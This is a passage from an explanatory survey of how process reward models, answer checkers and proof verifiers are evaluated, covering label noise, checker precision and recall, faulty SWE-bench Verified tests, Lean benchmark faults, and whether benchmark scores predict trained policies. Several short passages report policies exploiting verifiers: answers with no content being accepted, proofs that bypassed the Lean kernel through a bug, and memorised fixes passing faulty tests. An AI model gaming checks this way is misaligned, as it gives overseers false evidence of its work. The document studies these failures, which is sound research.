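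A language model created the errors in PRMBench. Five volunteers then checked 10% of the items and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. This explains why other papers disagree about whether humans annotated the benchmark. Human testers scored 83.8 on it, compared with 68.8 for the best of 25 models.

Planting errors in solutions shows which kinds a PRM misses. On PRMBench, Zhang and colleagues' larger PRM scored 73.7 on false statements but only 50.4 on redundant steps. The lower score is hardly a failure, because a redundant step can be correct and developers train most PRMs to judge correctness. PRMBench therefore partly measures how well a PRM's judgments match the benchmark's definition of a good step.

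Planted errors may also differ from the ones policies make. When a policy misunderstands a problem, the mistake usually affects everything that follows, whereas GPT-4o inserts an error into a sound solution. On PRMBench, Skywork-PRM-7B trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' released PRMs, by 0.4 points overall and by 2.5 on the soundness errors. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, which draws on similar problems, it trails by 24 points. The two benchmarks use different scoring formulas, but a discrepancy this large suggests that success with planted errors poorly predicts success with natural ones.

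Even a model that locates the faulty step may not understand the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly flagged the second step of a counting problem about handshakes but then gave the answer as 22 instead of 12. The paper therefore requires the critic's correction to lead to a valid solution as well. This is a good test for model verifiers, but it can't be applied to an ordinary PRM, which outputs only scores.

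### Solutions that correct themselves

Reasoning models often notice and fix their own mistakes. One might write 24 − 5 = 18, then "Wait, 24 − 5 is 19", and finish correctly with 38. Under ProcessBench's rule, this solution still counts as faulty, with its first error in the second step. PRM800K has a related limitation, because its annotators stopped at the first error and left the later steps unlabelled.

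Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, designed a PRM that allows for such repairs. It estimates the probability pₜ that the reasoning is free of unresolved errors after step t:

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ

where αₜ is the chance that step t breaks sound reasoning and βₜ the chance that it repairs faulty reasoning. Suppose p is 0.98 after the first step of the egg solution. The wrong subtraction, with α = 0.95 and β = 0, lowers it to 0.05. The correction, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.90, raises it to 0.90. The lowest score and the product would still reject this solution, while the last score would accept it.

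Gan and colleagues report that their PRM outperforms Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search, where the PRM discards the policy's weak partial solutions, and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Their PRM uses a newer base model, which may account for some of the gains. If these tests score only final answers, as is usual, the results show that the PRM is more useful, but not that it judges steps better.

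### Steps in agent tasks

Successful runs can contain bad steps in agent tasks too. For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues labelled runs by five policies on four sets of tasks. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were wrong or harmful, depending on the set. In failed runs, between 25.5% and 64.3% of steps were correct and useful. A reward based only on the outcome would treat all the steps in a run alike.

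Counting correct steps can mislead as well. The smallest policy, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, so it had fewer chances to make further mistakes.

Across the 20 language models tested as judges, accuracy at labelling steps had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy at predicting whether the run succeeded. This is encouraging for anyone who can afford only outcome labels, but the models range from 3 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of early 2026, and differences in general ability would produce much of the correlation. Some models with similar outcome accuracy, around 57%, differed markedly in step accuracy. The models also labelled too many steps as correct and had most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later in the run.

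The rule that later steps inherit an earlier error seems to help strong judges. Without it, best-of-8 accuracy on GAIA with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 64.2% to 50.9% in thinking mode but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% without thinking. The changes are only about seven tasks and two tasks, respectively.

### Counting only answers with right reasoning

The same problem affects the evaluation of policies. Researchers debate whether reinforcement learning with an answer checker gives a policy new abilities or only makes it more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Yue and colleagues supported the second view in 2025, finding that with enough attempts, models without this training match and then overtake trained ones on pass@k.

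With many attempts, however, pass@k counts many lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer at least once on about 64% of problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If c of n sampled solutions have the right answer, the usual estimate of pass@k is

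pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. CoT-Pass@K replaces c with the number of solutions that have both a right answer and right reasoning. Suppose three of eight solutions to the egg problem end in 38, but only one of the three is sound. With k = 4, pass@k is 1 − 5/70 = 93%, and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 35/70 = 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. They used an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up as k grew. On CoT-Pass@K, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC, and it had none on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

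They also explain why a reward for right answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with right reasoning, α their chance of reaching the right answer, and β that chance for faulty reasoning. In GRPO with large groups, the average advantages are

right reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training favours right reasoning on average. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the advantages are about +0.84 and −0.36.

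But the average obscures the solutions that reach right answers through faulty reasoning. In this example, they make up 44% of the solutions with right answers, and each gets the same positive advantage, +1.04, as a sound solution with the right answer. Wen and colleagues' own training run is consistent with this. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet the verifier still found flaws in a substantial share of those solutions.

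### Does the judge check the reasoning?

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that CoT-Pass@K is only as good as its verifier. They checked some of the verifier's verdicts on difficult problems by hand and found it fairly reliable. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the verifier more systematically. They damaged 720 solutions with right answers, then gave the original and damaged versions to the verifier and two larger models. The table shows how often each model accepted the reasoning.

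| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle replaced | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer replaced | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer replaced everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference, and deleting the last quarter lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger verifiers reacted to a wrong final answer but accepted more of these solutions when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

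In CoT-Pass@K, the verifier judges only solutions with right answers, so the first two rows matter most. A sensible judge might forgive a single wrong number as a typing error, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. But they cite Sun and colleagues (2026), who wrote solutions with right answers and invalid reasoning and found that leading models accepted up to half of them as flawless.

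CoT-Pass@K adds little to pass@k for newer policies. With 64 attempts, the average difference between the two was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The smaller gap may mean that the newer policies reason better, but a verifier that misses damaged steps can't establish this.

The result for older policies is harder to dismiss. One of the larger verifiers accepted 61.6% of their right-answer solutions, compared with 94.8% for the newer policies, and four verifiers gave nearly the same average difference for the older group. Something in these solutions evidently affected their verdicts, perhaps missing steps or poor presentation. Many of the untrained model's right answers were therefore probably lucky, so Wen and colleagues have weakened the argument from pass@k. But they haven't shown that training adds new reasoning ability, since their verifier may partly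 reward the trained policy's way of writing.

Limits on answer length can affect scores more than the reasoning check does. When Taşaltı and colleagues let two Qwen3.5 policies write longer solutions, pass@64 on AIME 2026 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, and CoT-Pass@K rose by exactly as much. They recommend publishing how the verifier responds to planted errors and always reporting ordinary pass@k alongside CoT-Pass@K, at more than one length limit. Both practices take little extra work and would suit any model used to verify reasoning.

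### Grading whole proofs

Proof problems test reasoning more directly, because there is no final answer to guess. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) used human graders to check the proofs behind right final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar final-answer accuracy but differed significantly in how often their proofs were valid. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, human graders' scores for proofs had a correlation of only 0.51 with final-answer scores. GPT-5.4, the best model in the benchmark's later results, scored 75% on final answers over the 40 questions with both kinds of score, and gave a complete proof in an estimated 49% of cases over the whole set.

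Proof grades can also make best-of-N more reliable by measuring success by the proof instead of the final answer. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 proofs written by language models, on a scale from 0 to 7, and used the grades to develop an automatic grader. When this grader chose among 16 proofs per problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for choosing by the human grades. Part of the advantage over the right-or-wrong grader may come from the finer scale, because a right-or-wrong grader can't distinguish a nearly complete proof from a worthless one.

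Automatic grading has since become cheaper. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best inexpensive open models agree with reference pass-or-fail verdicts as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only when several judgements are unanimous makes the acceptance more trustworthy, but a majority vote rejects fewer valid proofs. However, the best judge varied by benchmark. *QEDBENCH* (2026) still describes grading university-level proofs as an open problem. For instance, a sound proof may rely on an advanced theorem that the course doesn't allow.

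The strongest evidence about policies still comes from human graders. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got all 42 in July 2026. The company submitted the solutions to the olympiad's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score. The best policies can therefore reason correctly through very hard problems, but six problems are too few to tell us much about how often they do so.

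Formal proofs don't need a human or model judge, because a program checks every step. If a proof passes, its reasoning is right, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, the best formal system solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems, far behind models that wrote ordinary proofs. Policies have since become much better at formal proofs, and the best one now solves nearly half of the problems in ArXivLean.

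## How reliable are the labels and the answer checkers?

Every score described so far compares a reward model's output with a label, and some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 90%, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%. Reward models also learn the errors in their training labels.

### Where experts disagree

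Labels for single steps come from human annotators, from a language model that acts as a judge, or from Monte Carlo estimation. Monte Carlo estimation, the method behind Math-Shepherd, measures how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard for the other two, but experts often disagree with each other. ProcessBench added a fourth and fifth annotator only when the first three disagreed about a solution. The table shows how often the first three all agreed.

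| Part of ProcessBench | Faulty solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is lower on faulty solutions partly because the annotators had to pick the same step, not just agree that there was an error. The table leaves out the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, nearly all for lack of agreement. With those included, the first three annotators were unanimous on slightly less than half of the solutions.

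ProcessBench discards unclear cases, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but its scores give little information about steps that experts find debatable. Annotators were shown a reference solution because they had hesitated over problems they didn't know how to solve. The reference helps on olympiad problems, but it could make a valid but unusual approach look wrong.

Other human labels are less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%.

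### Labels from a judge

For the comparison of step labels described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step of 860,000 solutions. This judge is lenient. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, it accepts 92.6% of the correct solutions but finds the first error in only 38.7% of the faulty ones. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on its labels is even more lenient. It accepts 97.1% of the correct solutions and finds the first error in 24.7% of the faulty ones.

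### How Monte Carlo estimation goes wrong

Monte Carlo estimation labels steps using only the reference answer, without a judge. In a common form, a step counts as correct if at least one of eight completions from it reaches that answer.

This can label a wrong step as correct. In the egg solution, the wrong subtraction "24 − 5 = 18" gets the label "correct" if even one completion repairs it. If each completion has a one-in-eight chance of making this repair, the chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66%.

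Labeling a step by whether any of eight completions succeeds can also mark a good step as wrong. Suppose an olympiad solution begins with a correct simplification, but the rest is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only one time in ten. All eight completions will fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, in which case the simplification is labeled wrong.

More completions don't solve the problem. With 32 completions, the good step would fail only 3% of the time, but the bad one would pass 99% of the time. A stronger model has the same tradeoff, because it finishes more of the hard solutions but also corrects more of the mistakes.

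Xie and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. They tried seven Qwen models for writing the completions, and the two sets of labels agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Using a larger model didn't help. Agreement was 63.1% with a general model of 32 billion parameters and 65.5% with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the annotators. If a fifth of the human labels in the test set are wrong as well, even a perfect method would agree with only about 80% of them.

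*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested Monte Carlo labelling on ProcessBench with four models to see where the labels were wrong. When a model rarely solved a problem, its labels tended to place the first error too early. When a strong model usually solved the problem, its labels tended to place the first error too late, because its completions had corrected the real one. A step's Monte Carlo label therefore depends on the model that wrote the completions, even though the step's correctness does not.

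### Repairing the labels

To keep bad steps from being labelled correct, Xie and colleagues used a language model to look for completions that reached the right answer by revising the step, and counted those as failures. Agreement with the human labels rose for every model, to a maximum of 71.0%. A PRM trained on the corrected labels reached an F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. It reached 57.4 when they also retrained it several times and replaced labels that differed sharply from its own predictions.

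To stop good steps from failing, Ding and colleagues divided a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in 15% of its completions from a given step, the step scores 0.75 instead of 0.15. Together with other changes, this raised a PRM's F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got with human labels. But Ding and colleagues had studied the errors on ProcessBench before testing on it, so the method may suit that benchmark better than others.

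Zhang and colleagues combined the judge with Monte Carlo estimation, keeping a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on these did much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter therefore removed much of the noise and reduced the training needed.

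Agreement between the two methods also can't remove errors that both make, and Qwen models supplied both sets of labels in this experiment. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent judges, because they make many of the same mistakes.

Other researchers have tried to produce labels faster. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step by how much it raises the probability that a model assigns to the right answer compared with wrong ones. This took 84% less time than Monte Carlo estimation, and the resulting PRM scored 58.8 on PRMBench instead of 38.8. But a step can make the right answer more likely without being correct, so the labels still don't exactly measure correctness.

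### Correct answers in the wrong format

Labels for complete answers can be wrong, although they seem easier because a program only has to compare the final answer with a reference. The same answer can take many forms, and the program may reject a correct one. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects "f(x)=2x" because the reference has spaces in it, and another in which the reference differs only by a plus sign before the infinity symbol.

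A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) measured both for three common checkers of mathematical answers. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86%, so the checkers rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall was lower on harder problem sets and on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which closely matched human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

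In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested answer checkers without labels by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is an error. Four checkers, each tested only on the formats it claims to handle, accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates came from different settings of the same software library. With the library's default settings, 93% of the errors involved spaces, line breaks and punctuation, errors that developers can easily fix. These rates don't measure how often a checker fails in practice, because policies don't produce all these variants equally often.

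Xin also found a checker that accepts wrong answers. It allows a relative error of 0.0001 to allow for rounding. If the right answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is off by exactly that amount and passes. The checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the right answer was smaller. This would be a serious fault for counting problems, which need an exact whole number.

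Outside mathematics, rule-based checkers do much worse. *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers many subjects, tests checkers on 50,000 answers that the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%, while a model verifier trained for the task accepted 78.7%. Gemini may have wrongly approved some of these answers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

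The reference answer can also be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's wrong answers to use as deliberately false labels. On inspection, 16.4% of them were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the checker had marked an equivalent answer as wrong.

### VerifyBench and its hard variant

VerifyBench tests how well verifiers judge answers against a reference answer. Yan and colleagues took questions from 41 sources and collected answers from 22 language models. At least two people labeled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares math-verify, a popular rule-based checker, with the most accurate model verifier on each set.

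| Scorer and set | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, main set | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, main set | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| math-verify, hard set | 76.2% | 83.0% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, hard set | 71.4% | 65.9% | 75.4% | 71.3% | 72.6% |

The model verifier is wrong on 4.2% of the main set, compared with 54.1% for math-verify. But math-verify's score of 8.6% on text answers can't come only from rejecting correct ones, since half the answers in the main set are wrong. Yan and colleagues probably counted an answer as an error whenever math-verify could not parse it, whatever its label. Math-verify beats GPT-4o on the numbers and expressions in the hard set, which are the types of answer it is designed for.

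This supports using a model verifier to check only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. When Huang and colleagues tested this combination, it raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%.

The best verifier's error rate of 27.4% on the hard set is also a poor estimate of how often it fails on ordinary answers, because Yan and colleagues chose items on which five strong models had split three to two. At most three of the five can be right on any such item, so their average accuracy could not exceed 60% unless they changed their verdicts when run again. Their reported average is 60.6%, so their low scores are largely a result of the selection. GPT-4o wasn't one of the five, but it probably has trouble with many of the same items. The hard set is still useful for comparing verifiers.

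Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the main set fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. With it, the models still made avoidable mistakes, such as rejecting the right values because they were in a different order, or a correct expression because it wasn't simplified.

Later studies show that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while model verifiers tend to accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while a model verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Model verifiers can also accept answers with no content, which a policy may learn to exploit during training. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

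Error rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem, which a single average would hide. One verifier that worked without a reference rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter.

### Tests that reject working code

For code, the label comes from running tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask for a fix to a real software project, was one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark was released in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

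OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

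OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is lower. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. Faulty tests can therefore reward contamination, since a model that has memorized the original fix can use the name the tests require. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

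Tests can also accept broken code. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program searched for weaknesses in the tests for a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For 28.5% of those tasks, it found a wrong fix that passed. Stricter tests don't automatically solve this. When language models wrote additional tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the original fix.

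### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

The chance that an answer accepted by a verifier is correct depends on what share of all the answers are correct. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers to very hard problems, 1% of them are correct, and a verifier is right 99% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. It accepts 99 of the 100 correct answers and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only half of the answers it accepts are correct.

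In general, let p be the share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The table gives the precision of this verifier and of one with the 95.8% accuracy that Qwen3-32B reached on VerifyBench, assuming it is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers.

| Share of correct answers | Verifier with 99% accuracy | Verifier with 95.8% accuracy |
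|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 18.7% |

A balanced benchmark such as VerifyBench corresponds to the top row. Such a benchmark makes a verifier's approval look much more reliable than it is on problems that the policy rarely solves. During training on those problems, a large share of the rewarded answers could be wrong. The 99% precision that Huang and colleagues report for rule-based checkers also holds only for the mix of answers they tested.

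Balanced benchmarks remain useful if they report accuracy on correct and wrong answers separately. Two verifiers can both score 98% on a balanced set even if one accepts every correct answer and 4% of the wrong ones, while the other accepts 96% of the correct answers and no wrong ones. When only 1% of the answers are correct, the first verifier's precision is about 20% and the second's is 100%. ProcessBench also contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but Zheng and colleagues publish both accuracies alongside the F1, so users can work out what performance to expect on their own mix of solutions.

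Requiring several approvals also helps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof verifier that checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if every check approves. If the errors were independent, eight checks at 99% accuracy would almost never accept a wrong proof and would still accept 92% of the correct ones. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes from one check to the next, so the real benefit is smaller.

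### What a formal proof guarantees

Proof assistants come closest to a verifier that accepts no wrong answers. In Lean, the most common one in this field, the user writes a statement and its proof in a programming language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. The reliability of this check doesn't depend on how long the proof is, who wrote it, or how rarely the policy succeeds.

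The set-up still needs care, because a policy may bypass the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a fault in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three of the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom use a program that compiles each proof in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly the given statement without extra assumptions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of five AI models, solved 3% of the conjectures, and the others solved none. When success is this rare, even a verifier with 99% accuracy would produce many false successes.

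The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Lean also has conventions that ordinary mathematics doesn't. It defines 2 − 3 as 0 for whole numbers from 0 upwards, and it defines division by zero as 0. A translation that overlooks these conventions can make the formal statement trivial or impossible to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks for such faults. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which were backed by a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Many problems appear in several versions, so these counts don't give the share of faulty problems. The faults can lower or raise scores. Two AI provers solved none of 20 faulty problems, but after the problems were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, the faults had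 made some statements easier than the originals, and correcting them lowered the scores.

Even experts find it hard to judge a translation. The formal version of one linear algebra exercise omits the condition that a space has finite dimension. The theorem holds without that condition, given the axiom of choice, which Lean provides, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider the condition necessary and criticise the omission. Language models can help to find candidates for review. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but it was right in only 24% of the cases it flagged.

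### Machine-checked results and what they settled

The wording of a formal problem statement matters a great deal. In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm the formal statement before people got excited. Aristotle turned out to have proved a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended.

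Adamczewski and Bloom review a larger effort from 2026, in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. All nine proofs are valid, but they cover only seven problems, of which four were unambiguously solved. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set, which has several precise definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. For the other two problems, the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

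A count of checked theorems can mislead in a similar way. *ProofVMM* (2026) examines 21 auxiliary theorems contributed to a formal mathematics project. The kernel accepted all of them, but none was needed for the main theorem, which remained unproved. An agent had spent several turns on statements about input vectors before it checked the project's files. In those files, the number it was using counted the coefficients of a polynomial.

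Formal proofs are an excellent source of positive labels for reward models when people have checked the formal statements, as Bloom did for the 18 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a program had translated. Automatic translation makes these labels less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that when a system translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them, only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

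Negative labels are harder to get. Proving the negation of a statement shows that the statement is false, but failing to prove the statement does not. The policy may have a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, or the argument may rely on a known theorem that is not yet in Lean's library. Labelling every such failure as wrong would train a reward model to reject correct mathematics because it is hard to formalise.

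## Does a higher benchmark score mean a better trained policy?

A reward model with a higher benchmark score usually selects better answers, but training with it often doesn't produce a better policy. To test this, researchers train a policy with each of several reward models and correlate the results with the benchmark scores. They have found correlations from below zero to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, the policy and how they measured success. Correct labels and new test items don't fix this mismatch, because training depends on properties of a reward model that ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

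### The first studies of trained policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from the same language model by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. Each of the ten took a turn as the ground truth while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the copy ranked two RewardBench answers in the same order as the ground truth. They also measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when they optimised it for the copy:

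share of improvement = (G(policy optimised for copy) − G(start)) / (G(policy optimised for ground truth) − G(start))

where G is the average ground-truth score. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO. Policies trained with equally accurate reward models often differed widely.

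The results for mathematics were worse. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics items had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Accuracy on safety items predicted the PPO results in mathematics better, with a correlation of 0.31. One reason may be that every right answer in RewardBench's mathematics part has a box around it, so two reward models can agree on those items by favouring the box. The experiment also used another reward model as the ground truth, so a "better" mathematics policy was one that this model scored higher, whether or not the policy's answers were right.

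Wen and colleagues also looked for test items that predict training results better. For PPO, the most useful items compared a very good answer with a middling one, while for best-of-N they compared a middling answer with a poor one. The PPO result makes sense because a policy's answers improve during training, so the reward model increasingly has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67.

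Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of a simulated ground truth. They had nine reward models near the top of RewardBench each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones and trained a policy on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from a fixed set of pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the policies' answers. The trained policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained policy. Four of the nine, including the one trained with the largest reward model, were rated slightly below the untrained policy.

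The ratings were negatively correlated with RewardBench scores, while their correlation with accuracy on PPE's human-preference pairs was 0.77. With only nine reward models, however, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and this measure was the best of many that Frick and colleagues compared. All nine reward models also had high RewardBench scores, so despite the negative correlation, the benchmark may still distinguish good reward models from bad ones over a wider range.

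They also found that, among the tests of correctness, mathematics was the best predictor of the users' votes. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the votes better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any subject that the reward model judges badly.

The Qwen team also found, while developing its Qwen2.5 models in 2024, that reward models with higher benchmark scores did not necessarily produce better policies.

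### Good for selection, less so for training

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with RewardBench 2, which uses previously unreleased prompts. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, on seven tests that included GSM8K and MATH. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of their choices. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. The 113 reward models vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the benchmark is more useful for avoiding poor reward models than for choosing between two good ones.

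Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those with scores between 49.8 and 68.5, a range of almost 19 points, all produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some differences may not show up in these results, because they report the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model. A reward model that improves the policy at first and later damages it can look as good as one that stays reliable.

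Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu 3 8B SFT policy, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Results also fell when the reward model trained only on Skywork prompts while the policy trained on Tulu prompts. Weakening the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point didn't close the gap. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

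Both experiments used the Tulu policy, so these reward models could pick good answers from it and still train it badly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model. This is sensible advice, but it means that developers can't use a public ranking to choose a finished reward model for training.

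*Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. It tests reward models on answers tailored to individual users, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a reward model can judge mathematics.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

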